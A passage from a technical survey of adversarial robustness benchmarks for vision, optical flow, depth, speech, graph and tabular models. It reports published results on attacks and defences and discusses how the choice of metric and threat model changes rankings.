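| Faster R-CNN | Standard | 4.3% | 15.4% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| YOLOF | Standard | 18.5% | 33.7% | 72.8% | 19.4% |
| DINO | Standard | 14.1% | 32.0% | 62.8% | 39.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial | 3.1% | 3.8% | 13.9% | 56.3% |
| YOLOF | Adversarial | 21.0% | 22.5% | 57.7% | 34.1% |
| DINO | Adversarial | 9.4% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 77.8% |

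Of the three undefended detectors, Faster R-CNN missed the fewest signs under the largest patches but had the lowest mAP. The two measures can rank detectors differently because the miss rate uses one confidence threshold, chosen on unaltered images, while mAP covers all thresholds and also counts false detections. Someone choosing a detector for a car would need to know whether missed signs or false detections matter more.

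Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less of a threat than earlier work suggested. This is fair for small patches, but large ones were still very effective. In a simpler version of the benchmark, which groups the signs into 11 shapes and sizes, two 10×20 patches succeeded on 82% to 86% of the signs that the undefended detectors had found.

Crude simulations can exaggerate the threat from patch attacks. Many earlier studies pasted patches onto a drawing of a sign and placed it on a random background. With a 10×10 patch, this method gave success rates of 73.1% against Faster R-CNN and 88.6% against YOLOF, compared with 39.2% and 38.9% for realistic patches on real signs. The drawing therefore also made YOLOF look much easier to fool than Faster R-CNN, when their rates on real signs were nearly equal. Lighting made more difference than viewing angle. Leaving out the lighting step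 lowered mAP under attack by 15 points for Faster R-CNN and 17 for YOLOF.

Adversarial training worked surprisingly well. The trained DINO even missed fewer signs with patches than without, which Hingun and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the patches it saw in training. It may have learned to treat an adversarial pattern as a clue that a sign is present. To check for hidden weaknesses, they designed a separate patch for each sign, which raised the attack's success rate from 0.1% to 2.7% against DINO and from 5.1% to 16.0% against Faster R-CNN. The defence seems real, but they call for more research before anyone relies on it.

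### Can a defence remove the patch?

Many defences try to find and erase an adversarial patch before the image reaches the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 such defences, using 94 patches from 13 attacks on 11 detectors. The dataset has 94,000 images, and the main test uses patches that hide people from detectors.

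Without a defence, the average AP for people was 30.7%. Three defences raised it to about 76%, but they differed more in the worst case. The lowest AP for any detector was 55.8% with NutNet, 46.9% with NAPGuard and 41.0% with PAD. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for use in a car.

Which defence ranked best depended on the metric. Some earlier studies judged a defence by how accurately it located the patch. NAPGuard was the best at this, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches. A defence can outline a patch imperfectly and still erase enough of it to stop the attack.

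Natural-looking patches, which might resemble a dog or a cartoon, did little damage even without a defence. One kind, called GNAP, left AP at 73.5% with no defence, compared with 36.6% for an ordinary attack called T-SEA. Most defences improved AP only slightly against natural-looking patches, which made them seem the hardest to defend against. But all six defences in this comparison ended with a higher AP against GNAP than against T-SEA, so T-SEA would still hide an attacker better.

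Zheng and colleagues also tried attacks adapted to each defence. These easily bypassed SAC, a defence that segments the patch, but had little effect on PAD. One suggested reason is that PAD contains a large, complex model, which makes it hard for an attacker to use gradients. As with the defences that RobustBench excludes, PAD may seem robust only because nobody has found the right attack yet.

Most of these tests use clear pictures. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combined patches with natural noise and tested detectors on COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. The patches were not designed for detectors. The patches alone lowered one Faster R-CNN model's mAP from 36.9% to 33.6%, while patches and noise together lowered it to 20.9%. Noise also lowers mAP on its own, so the larger drop doesn't necessarily mean the patches became more effective.

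### Does a robust backbone make the whole model robust?

Most segmentation models and detectors start from a backbone pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. A developer could instead start from one of the adversarially trained classifiers that RobustBench offers.

Croce and colleagues tested this for segmentation. The table shows pixel accuracy under SEA for models that share the UPerNet design on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes. All the models were adversarially trained on segmentation, with two or five attack steps per batch.

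| Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 50 | 93.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% |
| Standard | 5 | 50 | 91.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% |
| Standard | 5 | 300 | 92.8% | 88.6% | 71.5% |

With little training, the model was robust only if it started from a robust backbone, and was otherwise useless. With six times as many epochs, the standard backbone caught up, so the main benefit of the robust backbone on this dataset was shorter training. On the harder ADE20K dataset, the robust backbone did better even with a quarter of the training. It kept 56.2% accuracy at 4/255 after 32 epochs, compared with 52.2% for the standard backbone after 128 epochs.

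These results don't show that a backbone stays robust after ordinary training on a new task, because every model compared was also adversarially trained on that task. Accuracy also makes the models look better than mIoU does, since the 71.7% accuracy in the table corresponds to an mIoU of 34.6%.

The evidence for detectors is less direct, but a robustness ranking of classifiers may be a poor guide to them. In DetecBench, the TOOD detector was relatively robust with a Swin-B backbone and among the least robust with ConvNeXt-B. In the 2025 comparison of classifiers after adversarial fine-tuning, the two backbones ranked close together, with ConvNeXt-B slightly ahead.

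Backbones may also affect which attacks transfer. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that attacks transferred well between Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which outlines each object, when both used ResNet-50. Attacks built on Mask2Former with a Swin backbone didn't fool the same Faster R-CNN. This fits the idea that models with the same backbone share weaknesses, but Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN are also alike in most other respects. A robust backbone might help a detector, but neither result tests one.

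### Motion and depth have no label to flip

Optical flow is the apparent motion between two frames of a video. For every pixel, a flow model estimates a horizontal movement u and a vertical movement v. The usual measure is the end-point error, the distance between the estimated and true movements:

error = √( (u − u*)² + (v − v*)² )

where u* and v* are the true values. If a pixel really moved 3 to the right and 4 down and the model reports no motion, the error is 5 pixels. Evaluators average this over the image.

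Optical flow has no classes, so an attack has no natural threshold for success. The attacker either makes the error as large as possible or pushes the output towards a chosen false motion, such as no motion at all. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022) therefore proposes separate measures for the strength of an attack and the robustness of a model. The average error can also mislead. An error of 1 pixel everywhere and an error of 200 pixels on half a percent of the image give the same average, but only the second could make a parked car appear to be moving fast.

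Some segmentation attacks also don't work on optical flow. SegPGD has to sort pixels into correct and incorrect, which for flow requires an arbitrary cut-off. CosPGD uses only the similarity between the output and the ground truth, which allowed it to be applied to flow.

As in detection, results for optical flow depend on whether the attacker alters a patch or the whole image. *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019) showed that a patch covering less than 1% of the image can seriously disturb the estimated motion. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021) traced this weakness to poor design details and to the aperture problem (a small window on a moving edge doesn't reveal motion along the edge). Correcting the design made networks robust to such patches, but imperceptible changes to the whole image still completely distorted the output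 of every network tested.

*FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) is the largest robustness benchmark for optical flow estimation. It covers 57 trained models on three datasets, with nine attacks and 23 kinds of corruption. The models that were most accurate on standard tests consistently lacked robustness to both attacks and corruptions.

Stereo depth estimation is similar but needs only one number per pixel. The model compares a left and a right image and estimates the disparity, which is how far each point shifts sideways between them. Depth is inversely proportional to disparity, so the same disparity error changes the estimated depth more for distant objects. If a camera pair's depth in metres is 350 divided by the disparity in pixels, underestimating the disparity by 5 pixels moves an object from 10 metres to 11.7, or from 35 metres to 70. Two attacks with the same end-point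 error could therefore have very different consequences for a car.

*DispBench* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) provides five attacks and 15 corruptions for disparity estimation, but covers only four model designs and two datasets. Its main analysis is about corruptions. On a synthetic dataset, noise raised the average error from under 10 pixels to as much as 100. Two newer transformer models were more accurate than two older convolutional ones on unaltered images, but much less accurate in simulated snow, frost and fog. *RobustSpring*, a newer benchmark for optical flow and stereo, applies 20 corruptions that stay consistent over time and between the two cameras. It doesn't include adversarial attacks, so a good score would be weak evidence that a model can resist them.

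## What changes when the input is speech, a graph or a table?

Limiting how far each number in the input may move works fairly well for images, because people can hardly see a small enough change to every pixel. For other inputs, this limit often misdescribes what an attacker can do. Listeners may miss noise during loud speech but hear it clearly in a pause. Someone attacking a social network can open fake accounts but can't edit other people's friendships. Slightly changing one number in a loan record may make the record impossible. Benchmarks for these inputs therefore add other limits or replace this one, and the choice can change how models rank. Among five models tested on loan data, one ranked last when the attack ignored the rules of the data and first when the attack followed them.

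### Recognising a speaker

Speaker recognition, which tells people apart by voice, is the closest counterpart to face recognition because it also uses embeddings and thresholds. But most speaker systems first convert the sound wave into acoustic features, which describe the strength of each frequency band in each short slice of time. The attacker alters the wave, so the change has to survive this conversion.

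Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, built SpeakerGuard, a test platform with seven attacks, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Their main test used 1,000 recordings of ten people. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 65 of the 65,536 levels in a 16-bit audio file. They saved every altered recording as 16-bit audio before testing it, so no attack could rely on changes too fine to store.

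Because an ℓ∞ budget doesn't show how audible a change is, they also measured the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀( power of the speech / power of the added noise )

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 30 dB, the speech has 1,000 times the power of the noise. The SNR doesn't account for when the noise occurs or how people hear it, so the platform adds PESQ, a standard estimate of perceived quality. PESQ compares the loudness of the original and altered recordings across frequencies. Scores run from −0.5 to 4.5, and a higher score means the altered recording sounds closer to the original.

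| Attack | Speakers identified correctly | SNR | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | – | – |
| FGSM | 42.3% | 28.5 dB | 2.23 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0% | 32.8 dB | 2.85 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 0% | 51.4 dB | 4.19 |
| Kenansville (black-box) | 8.0% | 8.7 dB | 1.87 |

FGSM and PGD had the same budget, but PGD's noise was quieter and did far more damage. The Carlini-Wagner attack defeated the system with roughly 70 times less noise power than PGD. An attack can succeed without noticeably lowering the sound quality, which someone who listened only to the PGD recordings might not realize.

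In this test, the system picks the most similar of ten enrolled speakers, and the attack succeeds if it picks the wrong one. The test resembles face recognition but has no verification threshold. Chen and colleagues suggest that results for verification could be similar. That is plausible for an attacker who wants to avoid recognition, but a bank that uses voices as passwords needs to know how hard impersonation is, which depends on the threshold.

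The team also tested 22 ways of transforming a recording to remove adversarial noise. Most failed against adaptive attacks, as blurring and filtering did for faces, although adding random noise had looked very good at first, keeping 76% to 81% accuracy under PGD. The best defence combined adversarial training with a step that groups similar slices of the acoustic features and replaces each group with its average. Compared with adversarial training alone, it raised accuracy by 13.6% and made the attack take about 100 times as much effort.

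### Playing the attack through a loudspeaker

An attacker targeting a speech system may have to play the sound to a microphone instead of submitting a file. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) treats these as separate threat models, because the loudspeaker, room and microphone all change the signal. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes an attack that succeeded 98% of the time digitally and 50% over the air against one widely used type of speaker embedding.

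Attackers can prepare for this much as they can prepare a face image for cropping. They record or simulate a room's impulse response, the pattern of echoes that follows a short click, and apply it to the sound at every step of the optimisation. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists an attack on speaker verification that does this.

### Transcribing speech

Speech recognition turns a recording into text, so an attack can succeed partly. The usual measure is the word error rate (WER):

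WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate (WER) is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words actually spoken. Suppose someone says "pay ten pounds to Anna". The transcript "pay ten thousand pounds to Anna" has one extra word and a WER of 20%, while "play tin pounds two Hannah" has four wrong words and a WER of 80%. The first transcript would be far more useful to a thief, despite its lower WER. WER is therefore a suitable measure for attacks meant to make transcripts useless. For attacks meant to produce a particular command, evaluators count how often the system transcribes the chosen phrase.

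*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) measures word error rate in 114 scenarios, which include accents, echo, background noise and two kinds of attack. One attack uses PGD to compute separate noise for each recording. The other computes a single noise pattern from practice recordings and adds it to every test recording, so the attacker doesn't need to know what people will say.

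Both attacks replace the pixel budget with an SNR limit between 10 and 40 dB. At 40 dB, the noise has a ten-thousandth of the speech's power, but at 10 dB it has a tenth, which anyone would hear. The main results average over these levels, so they don't show how much damage barely audible noise can do.

The table covers six of the nine English models in the main results. The last two columns give the rise in WER in percentage points. The benchmark adjusts the scores for ordinary disturbances according to how much each one lowers sound quality, so those scores aren't comparable with the scores for attacks.

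| Model | WER on clean speech | Ordinary disturbances | One pattern for all | Separate noise for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T | 5.9% | 15.0 | 10.9 | 69.1 |
| Canary | 6.0% | 17.5 | 14.8 | 61.7 |
| Whisper large | 8.0% | 13.0 | 6.2 | 53.6 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 33.5 | 13.9 | 36.8 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 33.6 | 2.7 | 88.5 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 42.4 | 16.6 | 31.1 |

Wav2Vec 2.0 large was the worst of the nine models at handling ordinary disturbances, such as traffic noise and echo, but the best at resisting adversarial noise computed for each recording. Its performance on ordinary disturbances was therefore a poor guide to its security against this attack.

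Shah and colleagues conclude that Wav2Vec models are the most robust to adversarial attacks, but this holds only when the attacker can tailor the noise to each recording. Under that attack, Wav2Vec 2.0 large did best of the nine models tested and Whisper base did worst. When the attacker used one noise pattern for all recordings, the positions of these two models were reversed.

WER may exaggerate some of the differences. On Spanish speech, tailored noise raised Whisper base's WER by 159.5 points. WER can exceed 100% only when the transcript contains extra words, so the model must have added many that nobody said. Whisper base therefore scores worse than a model that gets every word wrong without adding any, although both transcripts are useless.

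*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026) suggests that such attacks can also survive playback. When 100 English sentences were played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on smartphones, the word error rate (WER) was 7.45% for the unaltered speech and 78.23% for the altered speech. The low rate for unaltered speech shows that the room and the phones caused few of the errors. The attack changes acoustic features and uses a vocoder to turn them back into sound, so a limit on added noise would describe it poorly. All the tests took place indoors, with the phone facing the loudspeaker and the volume fixed, so the attack might do worse in a noisy street. A high WER also doesn't show that the attacker could choose the transcribed words.

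### Who can change a graph?

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as research papers joined by citations. A graph neural network classifies each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. An attacker can therefore change a paper's predicted subject without altering the paper, by changing what is linked to it.

Modification attacks change the existing graph. DICE, for example, removes links between nodes of the same class and adds links between nodes of different classes. Injection attacks add new nodes with their own links and leave the existing nodes and links alone. Injection is usually easier to carry out, because anyone can open a new account, but editing someone else's requires access to it.

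Earlier studies gave attackers different powers, which made their results hard to compare. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, therefore fixed one set of assumptions for both kinds of attack:

- The attacker knows the graph but not the model, and may query the model only a limited number of times.
- The model has already finished training on clean data when the attack happens.
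- The nodes under attack were not in the training data. In a 2020 competition, defenders could see these nodes in advance, so they could simply memorise the genuine ones and recognise the rest as fake.

The team also rejected a rule that earlier work had borrowed from images, that the altered graph should look like the original. Some studies, for example, required the distribution of links across nodes to stay about the same. Zheng, Zou and colleagues object that when the attack targets the training data, a defender who has the original graph can train on that instead, and a defender who doesn't has nothing to compare the altered graph with. A person can often tell that a photograph looks wrong without seeing the original, but nobody can do this with a graph of 600,000 papers. For injection attacks, the benchmark limits only the number of new nodes, the number of links each may have and the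 range of their feature values.

### Fake papers in a citation network

The largest of the benchmark's five graphs has 659,574 papers in 18 subjects, joined by 2.9 million links. The attacker may add 1,500 fake papers with up to 100 links each. About 198,000 papers are under attack, so each receives less than one fake link on average.

The table shows the share of papers that five models classified correctly, with no attack and under TDGIA, the strongest attack overall. TDGIA adds fake nodes in stages around weakly connected parts of the graph. GCN is a basic graph network, and R-GCN is a version designed to resist attacks. GAT uses attention to weight neighbouring nodes differently. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them stable.

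| Model | All papers, no attack | All papers, TDGIA | Papers with few links, no attack | Papers with few links, TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 68.0% | 56.6% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| GAT, layer normalisation | 68.5% | 59.7% | 60.8% | 43.9% |
| GCN, layer normalisation | 66.2% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| R-GCN | 65.9% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 56.1% |
| GAT, adversarial training | 67.9% | 67.7% | 59.7% | 59.5% |

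Papers with few links were much easier to attack. The papers in the table have two links on average, so one fake citation makes up a third of a paper's links. For papers with 13 links on average, TDGIA lowered the ordinary GAT's accuracy by less than one point.

Adversarial training lowered GAT's ordinary accuracy by only 0.1 points and left the TDGIA attack with almost no effect, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers lose several points and remain far from robust. The small attack budget may explain part of this difference. The attacks were also transfer attacks, with an ordinary GCN as the surrogate. Nobody attacked the adversarially trained GAT directly, so its 67.7% accuracy is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows the defence.

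Other parts of the ranking are uncertain too. TDGIA's result against the ordinary GAT has an error bar of 6.8 points over ten runs, and the order of the models differed between graphs. The leaderboard score is a weighted average over attacks, with about two-thirds of the weight on the most damaging one. This is more lenient than AutoAttack's rule that an image must survive every attack.

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* that, despite the shared rules, many studies still use different settings and may reach contradictory conclusions. They re-evaluated seven attacks and eight defences on six datasets, in more than 453,000 experiments. Under the same careful procedure, the attacks' performance differed substantially. Unlike the 2021 benchmark, theirs covers attacks on training data as well as on finished models.

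### Records that have to add up

A table holds one record per row, and the fields in a record often depend on each other. For a loan with equal monthly payments, the payment M follows from the amount P, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months n:

M = P · r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Suppose a model rejects the application in the first column below, and the applicant wants it to see a lower monthly payment.

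| Field | Original | Impossible change | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Yearly interest rate | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Term | 36 months | 36 months | 60 months |
| Monthly payment | £332.14 | £222.44 | £222.44 |
| Missed payments on record | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An ordinary PGD attack might produce the second column because it changes each field separately. The lender's software calculates the payment itself, so this record could never reach the model. The applicant can get the same payment by asking for a longer term, but she can't change her record of missed payments, which comes from a credit agency.

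Ignoring these rules can distort a robustness score in either direction. Suppose a model correctly rejects 100 risky applications, and an attack that ignores the rules gets 90 accepted, all with impossible records. An evaluator who doesn't check the records counts 90 successes and reports 10% robust accuracy. One who checks them and counts impossible records as failed attacks reports 100%. If an attack that follows the rules could get 60 applications accepted, both figures are wrong, and the true robust accuracy is at most 40%.

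### How the rules change the ranking

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts impossible records as failures. It covers more than 200 models, built from five neural network designs, and five datasets: loans, phishing links, network traffic from hijacked computers, malicious software, and the survival of intensive care patients. The rules for which records are possible differ widely between datasets. In the phishing data, for instance, a web address can't be shorter than the host name inside it. The network traffic data has 360 rules, and the loan data has nine.

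The benchmark's attack has two parts. The first is a version of PGD that adds a penalty for broken rules to its loss and repairs records as it runs. The second is a genetic search for records that fool the model, stay close to the original and break as few rules as possible. The search doesn't use gradients, so it can handle rules that have no gradient. Changes are also limited to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, so the benchmark adds the rules to the norm ball used in image testing.

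The table gives the results for loans. All the figures are shares of the risky loans that the model correctly rejects.

| Design | Standard, no attack | Standard, attack ignores rules | Standard, attack follows rules | Adversarial, no attack | Adversarial, attack follows rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
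| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |

The attack that did not enforce the rules never succeeded, so its column only ranks the models by ordinary accuracy. When the attack enforced the rules, STG rose from last place to first and RLN fell from second place to last. On the phishing data, RLN similarly fell from first, at 90.1%, to fourth, at 10.8%, even though the attack that did not enforce the rules sometimes succeeded there.

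Adversarial training changed the ranking of the models again. It made TabTransformer and RLN very robust on loans, but STG and TabNet began to miss most risky loans even without an attack.

These scores count only the loans that a model should reject, so a model that rejects every loan would score 100%. One version of TabNet, trained adversarially with synthetic data, did this and classified only 20.1% of all loans correctly. Simonetto and colleagues leave such collapsed models out of their main analysis, but milder cases remain. Adding synthetic data from a generator called CTGAN raised the adversarially trained TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 70.3% to 78.5%, but its accuracy on all loans fell from 59.0% to 52.6%. Part of the gain in robust accuracy came from rejecting more loans. Reporting how many good loans each model rejects would make this visible, much as a false rejection rate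 does in face recognition.

The benchmark also doesn't attack XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, although XGBoost predicted slightly better than all five neural networks on four of the five datasets. PGD can't follow gradients through decision trees, but the genetic search works without gradients, so it should be possible to compare XGBoost's robustness with that of the networks.

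More recent work studies tabular foundation models, which are first trained on many tables and then given labelled examples of a new task along with the record to classify. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tests them with the same two-part attack and the same limits on which records are possible.
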